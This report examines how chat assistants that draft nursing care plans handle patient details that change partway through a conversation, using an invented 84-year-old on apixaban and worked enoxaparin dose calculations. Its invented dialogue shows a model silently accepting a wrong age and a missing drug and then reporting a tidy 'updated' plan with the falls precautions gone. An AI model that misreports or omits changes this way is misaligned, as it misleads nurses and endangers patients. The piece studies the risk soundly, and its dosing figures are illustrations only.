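# Language models as nursing care-plan assistants: unflagged changes to patient data and the need for clinician checks

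## Care plans, patient data and unflagged changes

A nursing care plan links a patient's nursing problems to goals, interventions and later evaluation. Nurses can now ask a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to draft a plan and revise it over several messages. The draft depends on the patient details that the nurse types in. If an age, a weight, an allergy or a list of medicines changes between messages and nobody points it out, the model may base the rest of the plan on the new value. The new value is sometimes right, but when it is wrong, the plan can read as fluently as before while describing care that doesn't fit the patient.

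### The nursing process

Nurses develop care plans through the nursing process, which StatPearls (2025), an online medical reference, traces to Ida Jean Orlando in 1958. It has five steps. In assessment, the nurse collects data, including what the patient or family reports and measurements such as vital signs, height and weight. In diagnosis, the nurse uses those data to judge how the patient is responding to a health problem. The nurse then sets goals and chooses interventions (planning), carries out the interventions (implementation) and compares the results with the goals (evaluation). The nurse may then adapt the plan to new assessment data, so the process is a cycle. According to the textbook chapter *2.4 The Nursing Process*, the American Nurses Association counts six components because it treats identifying outcomes as a separate step.

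*Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* (Abi Khalil, Saab and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a stroke to show how nursing diagnoses differ from medical ones. The medical diagnosis names the disease, while the nursing diagnoses for the same patient might include impaired verbal communication, a risk of falling and interrupted family processes.

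JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, includes validating data in its definition of assessment, along with collecting, organizing and documenting them. A nurse should therefore have checked a weight before it reaches a care plan. A chat assistant is used after that check and works from whatever data the message contains.

Open RN's *4.6 Planning*, a chapter of an open nursing textbook, illustrates a care plan with a patient called Ms. J., whose nursing diagnosis is fluid volume excess. Her interventions include repositioning every two hours, giving scheduled diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) as prescribed, and managing oxygen therapy with a respiratory therapist. The plan lists goals and expected outcomes alongside the interventions so that the next shift can see what the care is for.

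US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) require nursing staff to develop a care plan for each patient and keep it current. Keeping a plan current means updating patient details, so an assistant that treated every new value as an error would be of little use on a ward.

Many care plans take their wording from standard vocabularies. NANDA-I classifies nursing diagnoses, such as impaired mobility or risk for infection, and INKA's *NANDA-I Nursing Diagnoses* lists 2024–2026 as the current edition. (INKA, the International Nursing Knowledge Association, was called NANDA International until May 2026.) The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) lists what nurses do for patients, and its eighth edition has 614 interventions, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*. The Nursing Outcomes Classification (NOC) describes patient outcomes, each with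 a five-point scale. According to the National Library of Medicine, its purpose is to evaluate the effects of nursing interventions. Nurses can use all three in one plan to link a diagnosis to an intervention and an outcome. Standard wording does not prevent errors in the patient data, so a model can still put a correctly worded NANDA-I diagnosis in a plan that gives the wrong age for the patient.

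### What nurses decide and what needs a prescriber

A nurse can carry out some parts of a care plan alone. OpenStax's *14.2 Types of Interventions* includes emotional support, help with daily activities, teaching in self-care and the prevention of falls and pressure ulcers in this group. To give medication, the nurse first needs an order from a provider, whom Open RN describes as usually a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician's assistant. In US hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires staff to prepare and administer drugs in accordance with the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient. Other interventions, such as planning a diabetic patient's care with a dietitian, require several professions to work together.

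A chat assistant can blur the line between actions a nurse may decide on alone and those that need a prescriber's order, because it can put both in the same list and the same tone. For example, a nurse may decide to follow "Reposition every two hours", but "Give the lower dose of the anticoagulant" needs a prescriber's order, even if it is worded as a settled decision.

The division also affects where a second person would check a wrong detail. A mistaken dose should have to get past a prescriber before it reaches the patient. But if a wrong age leads the model to delete the precautions against falls, the altered plan can reach the bedside without an order, because those precautions are the nurse's responsibility. The nurse's part of the plan, though less dramatic, may therefore have fewer checks.

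### How a chat assistant holds patient details

In a conversation, a language model works from its context window. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers using Claude, this is the text that the model can draw on while it writes a reply, and the reply counts as part of it. The context window is separate from the model's training data. At each turn (one user message and the model's reply), the model receives the new message and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

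OpenAI's developer documentation calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless", so by default nothing carries over from one request to the next. A conversation continues only because the software supplies the earlier messages again, either by resending them or by storing a copy and drawing on it automatically.

A plain chat assistant has no field that holds one verified age for the patient. If a nurse first types 84 and later types 48, both numbers stay in the context window as text, and nothing marks either as correct. The model's replies stay there too, so a plan based on the wrong age becomes part of the input for the next answer. This is one route to propagation, the spread of one wrong detail into later calculations, recommendations and summaries.

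A hospital could connect the assistant to its records, giving the model a source record (the hospital chart or other original from which a patient detail should come) to check against what the nurse typed. The chart data would enter the same context window as the nurse's messages. Anthropic counts documents and results from connected tools as part of the context, along with every message. The model would still have to compare the chart data with the nurse's entry.

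If a model misses a change in a short conversation, the loss of earlier text is unlikely to be the reason. Most of the newer Claude models have a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the others have 200,000. A care plan with a few follow-up questions should fill only a small fraction of either, so the patient's earlier age is still available to the model. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as a conversation grows longer. Chat interfaces may also drop the oldest messages first, and a feature called compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. If the summary kept only the newer value, the window would no longer contain the conflict.

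In the two examples here, published work on AI-drafted care plans has mostly not had to deal with unflagged changes to patient data. TechTarget's *How AI in nursing could alleviate documentation burden* describes a prompting method from Fabiana Dos Santos and her team at Columbia University, who gave ChatGPT detailed patient information and a set of questions, and refined the method over 10 rounds with 22 hypothetical patients. Dos Santos told the outlet that nurses must review and validate the output. *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* (Gilart, Bocchino and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with practising nurses on three simulated cases. The researchers entered each case in a single interaction, so no detail could change partway through.

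### An invented patient

In an invented example, an 84-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg is in hospital for treatment of a clot. At home she takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, which makes blood less likely to clot. Her blood creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so its level gives an indication of how well they work.

In this conversation, which is also invented, her nurse types these details into a chat assistant and asks for a care plan. The model's draft is sensible. It lists the risks of bleeding and falls, and includes a check for new bruises every shift and a note to ask the prescriber how the apixaban from home fits with the new treatment. The nurse asks for a shorter section on mobility and gets one.

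In the third message, the nurse asks for a night-shift version and now describes the patient as a 48-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg, has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and is in hospital with a clot. Apixaban is no longer on the list. The model replies that it has updated the plan and produces a tidy page for "this 48-year-old woman". The new version omits the falls precautions that were based on her age and the question for the prescriber.

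Both differences are unflagged changes, which are patient details that differ from their earlier values with no statement that they changed or why. The model's reply is a case of silent acceptance, which means using a changed detail without mentioning the difference or asking about it.

The changed age is easier to notice than the missing apixaban because the two ages contradict each other, and the reversed digits look like a typing error. People who restate a case often leave out what they take as known, so a reader could reasonably assume that the patient is still on apixaban. But if a summary for the next shift omits the medicine, the night nurse may not know about it.

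Both changes also make the patient appear to be at lower risk than she is. An age of 48 gives a higher estimate of kidney function from the same creatinine, which can change the advice on a drug dose. With apixaban missing from the medication list, someone relying on the plan could give her another anticoagulant without knowing that she may already have one in her blood.

### Four explanations for the same text

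An unflagged change is not necessarily an error. If a different patient's weight is 70 kg in one message and 76 kg in a later one, the difference could have at least four explanations.

| Case | What happened | Weight the plan should use |
|---|---|---|
| Real clinical change | The patient has retained fluid, and the ward has weighed her again. | 76 kg |
| Correction of an earlier mistake | The 70 was a guess at admission, and the scale now shows 76. | 76 kg |
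| New mistake | The nurse meant to type 70 and hit the wrong key. | 70 kg |
| Mix-up of two patients | The 76 belongs to the woman in the next bed. | 70 kg, and every other detail in the later message is suspect |

A model that silently accepts the new weight is right in the first two cases and wrong in the last two. Silently keeping the old weight would reverse these results. No fixed rule about which number to trust can work in all four cases, because their text is identical.

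The kind of detail that changed offers some clues about the cause. Creatinine and weight can change within days, and medicine lists change whenever a prescriber changes an order, but age cannot fall. The invented patient therefore cannot have gone from 84 to 48, although the first figure might have been the typing error. Her missing apixaban is harder to explain. A prescriber may have stopped it on admission, she may never have taken it, or the nurse may have left it out by accident. A mix-up with another patient would explain both changes, but it is less likely because her weight and creatinine stayed the same.

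Clues like these can help a model judge how serious a concern is, but resolving it requires checking the source record or confirming the date of birth with the patient.

Abi Khalil and colleagues summarize a 2016 international standard for programs that support the nursing process. One of its criteria is that the program should generate alerts for conflicting data entries. The standard covers purpose-built decision-support systems within electronic nursing records, so it applies to a general chat assistant only as a principle. A chat assistant also has to find the conflict in ordinary prose before it can alert anyone.

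### Acceptable responses

The lightest acceptable response is to point out the difference and carry on. For the 76 kg patient, the model could add one sentence noting that the weight was 70 kg in the earlier messages and is 76 kg in this version. This response is suitable when the change is plausible and little in the request depends on it, or when an update is expected, as with a new blood result. The note takes a few seconds to read for a nurse who knows the reason for the change, and it shows a nurse who doesn't what to check.

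Asking the nurse is better when the advice depends on the value and a wrong one could do harm. This applies to allergies, anticoagulants and anything used to calculate a dose, as well as impossible changes such as an age that falls by 36 years. The model should hold back only the part of the plan that depends on the answer, so the nurse can still have the shorter section on mobility. If the pattern of changes suggests a mix-up, the model should ask which patient the message describes, because confirming a single number would leave the others in doubt.

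The model can give advice for each possible value when a nurse needs help before she can reach the chart. It might write that the falls precautions stay in place if the patient is 84, and that the nurse should reassess the need for them if the patient is 48. This works when one detail is in doubt, but two details with two possible values each require four versions of the plan. The invented patient's age and apixaban are both in doubt, so a question would be shorter and safer. Any decision about a drug remains with the prescriber.

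These responses have a drawback when the nurse was right. An unnecessary correction is a model's challenge to patient information that was correct. For example, a model would be making one if it insisted on 84 after the nurse had corrected the age to 48. A brief question is milder, but a nurse who has to answer one after every new weight and blood result may stop reading them. Whether the model questions a change should therefore depend on how implausible the change is and how much of the advice depends on it. The disappearance of the apixaban is quite plausible, but the model should still ask about it because so much of the advice depends on it.

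## How one wrong detail changes the advice

The invented patient's care plan went wrong when her nurse restated the case with an age of 48 instead of 84 and left out the apixaban. Suppose her clot is a deep vein thrombosis (one in a deep vein, usually in the leg) and her prescriber is treating it with enoxaparin, an injectable anticoagulant. The nurse asks the assistant what dose to expect so that she can check the order.

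### A wrong age in a dose calculation

Enoxaparin stays in the blood longer when the kidneys work poorly, so the right dose depends on creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Clinicians often estimate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

Creatinine clearance (mL/min) = ((140 − age) × weight in kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for women

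The patient weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. At 84, her estimated clearance is (56 × 50) ÷ (72 × 1.2) × 0.85, or about 27.5 mL/min. At 48, the 56 becomes 92 and the estimate rises to about 45.3 mL/min.

The two clearance estimates fall on opposite sides of 30 mL/min, the cut-off for a lower dose. In the current US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), the treatment dose for a hospital patient with this kind of clot is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, or 1.5 mg/kg once a day. Below the cut-off, it is 1 mg/kg once a day, so the 84-year-old should receive 50 mg a day. With the wrong age, the expected dose becomes either 50 mg every 12 hours, which doubles the daily amount, or 75 mg once a day, which is 50% more.

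An overdose of enoxaparin can cause bleeding, and the antidote, protamine, neutralizes at most about 60% of one measure of the drug's activity. In the clinical trials that Sanofi-Aventis summarizes, patients aged 65 and over had more bleeding complications than younger patients at full treatment doses. The wrong age would double the dose for someone who was already more likely to bleed.

Because the dose changes at a cut-off, a small mistake can have the same effect as a large one. If the nurse had typed 78 instead of 84, the estimate would have been 30.5 mL/min and the dose would still have doubled. A reader is much less likely to question 78 than 48.

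The opposite mistake is also harmful. If the patient is 48 and the nurse types 84, the estimate drops below 30 mL/min and the expected dose falls to half of what she needs, which leaves the clot undertreated. A model therefore can't make its advice safe by always assuming the older age.

### A weight in the wrong unit

The patient weighs 50 kg, or 110 lb. If the nurse reads 110 from a scale that shows pounds and types "110 kg", the estimated clearance at age 84 rises to 60.6 mL/min, which removes the reason for the lower dose. The error also raises the dose itself, which is 1 mg per kilogram. The result is 110 mg every 12 hours, or 220 mg a day, for a woman who should have 50 mg a day.

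| Details in the conversation | Estimated clearance | Enoxaparin at 1 mg/kg | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 years, 50 kg (correct) | 27.5 mL/min | 50 mg once a day | 50 mg |
| 48 years, 50 kg | 45.3 mL/min | 50 mg every 12 hours | 100 mg |
| 84 years, 110 kg | 60.6 mL/min | 110 mg every 12 hours | 220 mg |
| 48 years, 110 kg | 99.6 mL/min | 110 mg every 12 hours | 220 mg |

With both errors, the dose is no higher than with the wrong weight alone, but another warning disappears. Sanofi-Aventis advises staff to check patients with a clearance between 30 and 80 mL/min frequently for signs of bleeding, although their dose stays the same. A model that followed this advice would keep the bleeding checks if it made only one of the errors. With both, her clearance would come out at 99.6 mL/min, and her kidney function would no longer be a reason for the checks.

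The packaging would not expose the mistake either. Enoxaparin comes in graduated syringes that hold up to 150 mg, so a nurse could give 110 mg from one syringe.

Most errors in recorded weight are probably much smaller than a mix-up between pounds and kilograms. *Determinants of reliability of self-reported height and weight*, a cross-sectional study, compared enoxaparin doses based on patients' self-reported weight with doses based on calibrated measurements. At 1.5 mg/kg once a day, self-reported weight would have led to too low a dose for 121 patients (17%) and too high a dose for 559. The average shortfall was only 2.32 mg (about 1.5 kg of body weight), but the largest was 54 mg (36 kg). On the same regimen, confusing pounds with kilograms would add 90 mg to this patient's dose.

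### The missing apixaban

When the model omits apixaban from the medication list, no calculation changes, but the plan no longer includes a reason to delay the enoxaparin. Sanofi-Aventis advises prescribers to stop other anticoagulants before starting enoxaparin whenever possible, and to closely monitor any patient who must have both.

The timing matters too. According to the FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use*, the US label for apixaban, a patient who switches to another anticoagulant should stop apixaban and start the new drug when the next apixaban dose would have been due. If she takes apixaban twice a day and had a tablet at 8 a.m., her first enoxaparin injection should come at about 8 p.m. A model with no record of the apixaban has no basis for including this wait in its plan, and a nurse who relied on the plan could give the injection at 10 a.m. Both drugs would then be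 active at once, because apixaban's effect lasts at least 24 hours after the last dose.

Neither label lists the combination as a contraindication (a reason never to use a drug). A prescriber may have a reason to prescribe both, so the model should flag the order as a question for the prescriber, not as an error.

A missing entry can also lead to too little treatment. The FDA label for apixaban carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots. Enoxaparin would protect the patient during treatment, which lasts about seven days on average. If the team doesn't know that she takes apixaban, it may not decide whether she should restart it or take something else when the enoxaparin ends.

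Even if the apixaban stays on the list, a wrong age or weight can change its dose. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke, the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. It drops to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The invented patient meets the first two. If the model has her age as 48 or her weight as 110 kg, she appears to meet only one, and the dose doubles. These conditions don't apply when apixaban is used to treat a clot, so the model would also need the reason she takes it.

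Mistakes like these already happen without chat assistants. *Medication errors associated with direct-acting oral anticoagulants* analysed 199 error reports from Saudi Arabia between 2010 and 2020 that involved apixaban or two similar drugs, and 134 of them involved apixaban. Duplicate therapy, meaning two drugs from the same therapeutic category, was the error in 33 reports. Of the 109 hospital reports, 40 involved too low a dose and 20 too high a dose. These counts don't show how often mistakes happen, because they leave out unnoticed errors and correct prescriptions. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a systematic review that found at least one error in about 20% of prescriptions for this class of drugs.

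### Age in the nursing part of the plan

Age also determines whether some safety checks apply. The Beers Criteria, for example, list drugs that older adults should usually avoid. Mark Beers, a physician, first developed them for nursing homes in 1991, according to Firebaugh's teaching slides, *Medications-Beers Criteria* (2026). The American Geriatrics Society has maintained the list since 2011 and updates it regularly. *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023) includes drugs to avoid only in certain situations, such as when the patient has a particular disease. The society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025) announced a companion list of safer treatments.

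Suppose the night nurse asks the assistant about a drug to help an 84-year-old patient sleep. The patient's age is enough reason to compare the drug with the Beers list before anyone raises it with the prescriber. If the model has her age as 48, it could skip the comparison and still be following the criteria correctly, because the list doesn't cover people that young. If the drug makes her drowsy, she may be more likely to fall on the way to the bathroom.

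Precautions against falls and pressure injuries (bedsores) depend less strictly on age. If the nurse has written that the patient is unsteady on her feet or can't turn over in bed, that is a reason to include falls precautions or regular repositioning at either age. In the invented conversation, the falls precautions depended only on the patient's age, so they disappeared when it changed. A wrong age is likely to do more harm when the nurse has typed little about the patient's mobility.

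The drug and nursing errors also make each other worse. The same wrong age removes the precautions that might prevent a fall and doubles the expected dose of a drug that would make an injury bleed more.

### What the example depends on

The patient's true clearance is close to the 30 mL/min cut-off. If she weighed 55 kg instead of 50, her estimated clearance at age 84 would be 30.3 mL/min, and the wrong age would not change her enoxaparin dose. At 50 kg, changing her age from 84 to 48 changes the dose only if her creatinine is between about 1.1 and 1.8 mg/dL. Outside that range, both ages put her clearance on the same side of the cut-off.

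The Cockcroft-Gault formula also assumes that creatinine is fairly stable, so the estimate is unreliable when creatinine is rising or falling quickly, even with the correct age. A different formula might put her on the other side of 30 mL/min, and a hospital may have its own dosing protocol.

The example also assumes that the model uses the wrong detail, applies the formula correctly and gives a dose. A real model might flag the age as a possible error, give no dose or make an arithmetic mistake. The prescriber might also calculate the dose from the chart and never see the chat. The order would then correctly read 50 mg once a day, but the assistant's answer could lead the nurse to challenge it as too low.

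These calculations show how large the effect of an accepted error can be, but not how often models accept such errors or how often the resulting advice reaches a patient.

### Three routes of propagation

If one number in a formula is wrong, the result will be wrong too. The incorrect age of 48 gives a clearance of 45.3 mL/min, which leads to a dose of 50 mg every 12 hours. If the model shows its working, the nurse can see the age it used and repeat the calculation.

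When a safety check never starts, the error is harder to notice because the plan contains no wrong number. The plan has no line about apixaban, no comparison with the Beers Criteria and no falls precautions. To notice the omissions, a reader has to know what the plan should contain or compare it with an earlier version.

A wrong conclusion can also stay in the conversation after someone has corrected the detail behind it. Suppose the night-shift plan records a clearance of 45 mL/min, and the nurse corrects the patient's age to 84 the next morning. The 45 remains in the context window unless the model recalculates it. Later the patient has an epidural catheter, a thin tube near the spinal cord for pain relief, and the nurse asks how long after an enoxaparin injection the catheter can come out.

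The answer depends on how well her kidneys work, and waiting too short a time raises the risk of bleeding near the spinal cord, which can cause permanent paralysis. Sanofi-Aventis advises waiting at least 24 hours after the usual treatment doses. For patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min who receive 1 mg/kg a day, it advises clinicians to consider waiting at least 48 hours. A model that reuses the old figure could give the shorter time even though the latest message contains the right age. Experiments are needed to measure how often models reuse their earlier output in this way.

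### What a check of the text can catch

A model can recognize some errors from the text alone. A weight of 500 kg would almost certainly be wrong for this patient, and a creatinine of zero would make the formula impossible to calculate. The model can also detect a contradiction when both values are still in the conversation, as with the patient's two ages or an overnight change in weight from 50 kg to 110 kg.

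Suppose the nurse makes the same mistakes in her first message. She describes a 48-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg, has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and takes no regular medicines. Every detail is plausible, and no earlier version contradicts them. The model could follow the label exactly and recommend a dose that is right for the woman in the message but twice what the real patient should have. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the information it needs is not in the text.

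Other details sometimes suggest that one is wrong. If the nurse mentions that the patient retired twenty years ago, or pastes a laboratory report with a date of birth, the model can compare that with the stated age. A missing medicine is usually harder to detect. Many patients don't take apixaban, so a first message that omits it looks normal.

When nothing in the text suggests that a detail is wrong, someone has to compare the details with the source record. The model can still ask the nurse to check the age, weight and current anticoagulants against the chart before she uses a dose, but this helps only if she opens the chart. She may also need to find out where the weight came from, because a chart can contain a patient's own estimate. If it does, she may need to weigh the patient even if she copied the number correctly.

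## Expert ratings of AI-drafted care plans

Several research teams have asked experienced clinicians to rate care plans that models wrote from correct patient details, and the ratings are mostly favourable. But even a capable model can recommend the wrong dose if the nurse's first message contains a wrong age, and a rating may not reveal the error because it measures how well the plan fits the case description. If an 84-year-old woman's age were entered as 48, a rater who saw only that description could give full marks to a plan without the falls precautions she needs.

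### Plans drafted from correct details

The strongest results for these tools come from a hospital in Xi'an, China. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 summaries of the records of 120 real patients who had recently given birth. Each model drafted one nursing care plan per patient. Three clinicians, each with more than 15 years of experience, scored the 240 plans from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without knowing which model had written each plan. The researchers used the median of the three scores.

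ChatGPT's plans averaged 4.66 for clinical appropriateness, and all of them scored 5 for safety and 5 for triage, which covers when to refer the patient or call a physician. DeepSeek's plans averaged 3.61 for clinical appropriateness, 3.61 for safety and 3.27 for triage, but scored slightly higher than ChatGPT's for fit to the individual patient (4.24 against 4.07). A recent model can therefore write a usable first draft from a sound summary, although the choice of model matters.

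Gilart and colleagues set a narrower task. For each of three simulated cases, GPT-4 and 54 nurses chose one nursing diagnosis, one outcome and one intervention from multiple-choice lists, rather than writing a plan. A panel of 30 experienced nurses had already agreed on the correct answers over two rounds, accepting an answer if at least 60% of them supported it. Two evaluators then scored each choice from 1 to 4.

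| Simulated case | Diagnosis (nurses' median / GPT-4) | Outcome (nurses' median / GPT-4) | Intervention (nurses' median / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain) | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the median nurse on five of the nine items, the same on three and lower on one. But its score was 2 or lower on six items, so it beat the nurses without doing especially well. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the nurses, because it partly measured their familiarity with the wording. The answers used the NANDA-I, NOC and NIC vocabularies, and 46% of the nurses said they don't document diagnoses, outcomes or interventions in those terms at all.

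GPT-4 finished all three cases in 35 seconds, while the nurses took an average of 30 minutes per diagnosis. The 35 seconds covers only choosing the answers, which a nurse would still need time to check. Still, more than half of the nurses agreed that these vocabularies take a lot of time in daily practice, and without an AI draft, some patients may get a written plan with very little detail.

In *Can large language models facilitate the effective implementation of nursing processes in clinical settings?*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for these tools. They attribute unplanned care mainly to staff shortages and a lack of skill in writing plans. In their approach, a person does the assessment and fills in a structured form covering the patient's history, current health and psychological state. The model then generates nursing diagnoses, followed by expected outcomes and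 interventions, using a prompt the team refined over several rounds.

The team demonstrated the method on one patient with a glioma, a type of brain tumour. Three neurosurgical nursing experts agreed on a reference plan with 11 diagnoses and compared the models' answers with it. ERNIE Bot 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, matched seven of the 11 diagnoses exactly and came close on three. Moonshot AI, from a Chinese start-up, matched six exactly and came close on two.

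Earlier studies of ChatGPT had mixed findings on the quality of its care plans. Cao and colleagues suspect that structured prompts and human assessment explain the better results. Their test can't confirm this, because it covered only one patient and didn't include an unstructured prompt for comparison.

### Omissions and unsupported advice

Both models in the glioma test missed the risk of epilepsy, even after repeated prompting. Cao and colleagues suggest that the assessment form may have contained nothing that pointed to it, or that the models' training data may have been the cause. If the form was the reason, the experts identified the risk from their own knowledge and the models did not. A model that needs a written cue to raise a risk would also be unlikely to flag that apixaban had disappeared from the invented patient's medication list.

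Moonshot AI also added two diagnoses, abnormal urination and deficient knowledge, that the assessment did not support. When a user asks for diagnoses first and interventions second, the model's second reply can include goals and nursing tasks for an unsupported diagnosis.

In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots (DeepSeek, Qwen, Spark-Desk, WiseDiag and ChatGPT) 33 questions based on 10 clinical scenarios. They told the chatbots to give a final answer without an explanation, so the chatbots produced short answers and no care plans. Two oncology nurses, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on each of correctness, clarity and conciseness. The median total ranged from 10 out of 12 for ChatGPT and WiseDiag to 11.5 for DeepSeek.

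When the researchers reviewed the wrong answers, the difficulties seemed greatest with numerical thresholds, contraindications and questions that required combining several facts. Some answers read logically but recommended inappropriate care. This finding is tentative because the researchers had not defined error categories in advance, but it is relevant to the enoxaparin dose, which changes at a cut-off. A model may get such a decision wrong even when the nurse has typed the right age.

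The chatbots also answered 100 questions from a preparation book for a Chinese nursing examination, and all five passed, with scores from 77% to 93%. ChatGPT came second on these questions but tied for the lowest median on the clinical scenarios, so a high examination score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular patient.

### Age can change a plan without a formula

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that patient details shape the nursing part of a plan. In its scenario, a heart patient needs an intravenous infusion, the nurse can't find a vein, and the patient becomes distressed and insults the nurse. The researchers varied only the patient's sex, age group, income, education and place of residence (urban or rural).

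The researchers used these characteristics to create 96 patient profiles and sent each one to GPT-4 100 times, producing 9,600 care plans. Two researchers read every plan and recorded which of eight themes it contained. Almost all the plans included communication and emotional support, but whether a plan included other themes depended on the patient described.

| Patient described in the prompt | Themes that appeared more often | Themes that appeared less often |
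|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | Family support (1.62), pain and medication management (1.33) | Nurse training (0.78) |
| Female | Environmental adjustment (1.14) | Nurse training (0.86), safety management (0.90) |
| Rural | Family support (1.23) | Nurse training (0.78) |
| Less educated | Family support (1.10) | |
| Low income | | Environmental adjustment (0.90) |

The numbers are relative risks, adjusted for the patient's other characteristics. The 1.62 in the first row means that plans for patients aged 65 or over were 62% more likely to include family support than plans for a younger comparison group.

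The patient's age affected what GPT-4 put in the plan, even though no calculation in this scenario used it. Changing the invented patient's age from 84 to 48 moves her from the study's oldest group to its middle-aged group (30 to 49). She loses her falls precautions and might also lose advice about involving her family or managing her pain.

Expert ratings might not reveal such a change. Two cardiology nurses, each with more than 15 years of experience, rated 500 of the plans for safety, clinical applicability and completeness. The mean score was 4.47 out of 5. On all three measures, ratings of plans for the oldest and middle-aged groups differed by at most 0.10 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Judging each plan by itself, the raters could reasonably find two plans equally good even though one contained advice that the other lacked.

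Plans for low-income patients were less likely than those for high-income patients to mention environmental adjustment, yet raters scored them 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients. A high completeness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan covers the same topics as another version.

The results can't be applied directly to a change made mid-conversation. Each plan in the study started from a new request, but when a nurse asks for a revision, the model's context window already contains an earlier plan. The model might copy the family section from that plan even if the age has changed. Plans also vary by chance. Fewer than half of the plans included pain and medication management, so two plans for the same patient would often differ on it. If a section disappears from one revised plan, a nurse can't tell from that alone whether the new age was the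 cause.

### Which differences by age are justified

Some differences in care by age are good nursing. One example is checking a sleeping drug against the Beers Criteria. Another is using falls precautions as a sensible default for the 84-year-old until someone has assessed how steadily she walks. In these cases, a nurse can explain how the patient's age affects the care she needs.

The drop in nurse training is much harder to defend, because the nurse failed to find a vein in every version of the scenario and the patient's age is not a reason to stop learning from that failure.

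The other two age differences are less clear. A failed needle insertion can hurt at any age, and nothing in the scenario suggested that an older patient was in more pain. But the theme combined pain with medication, and extra attention to an older patient's medicines may be sensible. Family support could help someone who depends on relatives, but age alone doesn't show that she does. GPT-4 would do better to ask who helps her at home.

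Bai and colleagues treat the differences as bias, and they have reasons for concern. They cite research on nurses who overprotect older patients because they see them as fragile, or undertreat them because they expect little benefit. They also acknowledge that older patients often have more complex needs. Their study had no reference plans showing how much care should change with age, and no nurses wrote plans for the same profiles, so it can't show how much of the 62% increase in family support was appropriate.

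A wrong age can harm a patient in two ways. If the model treats the 84-year-old as 48, it may remove precautions that her real age justifies and apply any unfounded assumptions it makes about middle-aged patients. Correcting the age should restore the precautions, but the model would then apply any unfounded assumptions it makes about older patients.

### The limits of expert rating

Experienced raters don't always agree. The two oncology nurses gave the same total score to only 44% of the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, and they differed by at least two points on 28%. The medians of the best and worst chatbots were only 1.5 points apart, so the ranking is weak evidence that one chatbot is better than another. Agreement was higher for the care plans in Zhao and colleagues' study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three experts' average safety score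 was 0.84 for the plans but only 0.41 for answers to general questions about care after birth.

Combined scores can also hide a dangerous answer. On the 12-point scale for oncology nursing, a completely incorrect answer would earn 9 points if it were perfectly clear and concise. A separate safety score avoids that problem, but a rater can judge safety only for the patient described.

These studies mostly avoided doubtful patient data. Zhao and colleagues excluded hospital records with obvious inconsistencies that they could not verify. This was sensible for comparing how well two models write plans, but it removed the cases in which a model should stop and ask. The perfect safety scores therefore do not show what ChatGPT would do if a patient's record contained two different ages. Testing this requires false or altered inputs.

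None of the studies involved revising a nursing plan after a patient detail had changed. Cao and colleagues came closest by asking follow-up questions, but the patient data stayed the same. In a separate part of Zhao and colleagues' study, 120 women each asked three related questions about their recovery, but the researchers entered every question in a new conversation, so the models never had to reconcile one message with another.

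The studies also did not use the plans in patient care. A safety score of 5 is a clinician's judgement of the written plan, and none of the teams measured whether patients had fewer falls or bleeds. The scores do not show whether the tools save time in live hospital use.

Some of the results are also quickly becoming outdated. GPT-4, which both Gilart and Bai tested, is much older than ChatGPT 5.5. Newer models may write better plans, but better plans would not show how those models respond to an unflagged change in patient data. Zhou and colleagues could not identify the exact version of every chatbot they used, which makes their test hard to repeat.

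## Experiments with altered patient details

The models in the rating studies worked from correct patient details. Other researchers have inserted false or altered details, called planted errors, to see whether a model or a person notices them. In most of these experiments, the model receives all its material at once, as a batch of records or a single case description, so it has no earlier plan of its own to revise.

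The experiments cover three different problems, and a model would need a different kind of check to catch each one.

| Problem | Example with the invented patient | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Her age is 84 in one place and 48 in another | Comparing the two ages |
| Missing fact | Her medication list omits apixaban | Asking whether she takes an anticoagulant |
| Invented fact | Her results include a blood test that doesn't exist | Knowing which blood tests exist |

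A good result on one problem is therefore weak evidence about the others. A model can reject a fictitious blood test using medical knowledge alone, but it can't use that knowledge to determine whether a woman is 84 or 48.

### A changed age in one of ten records

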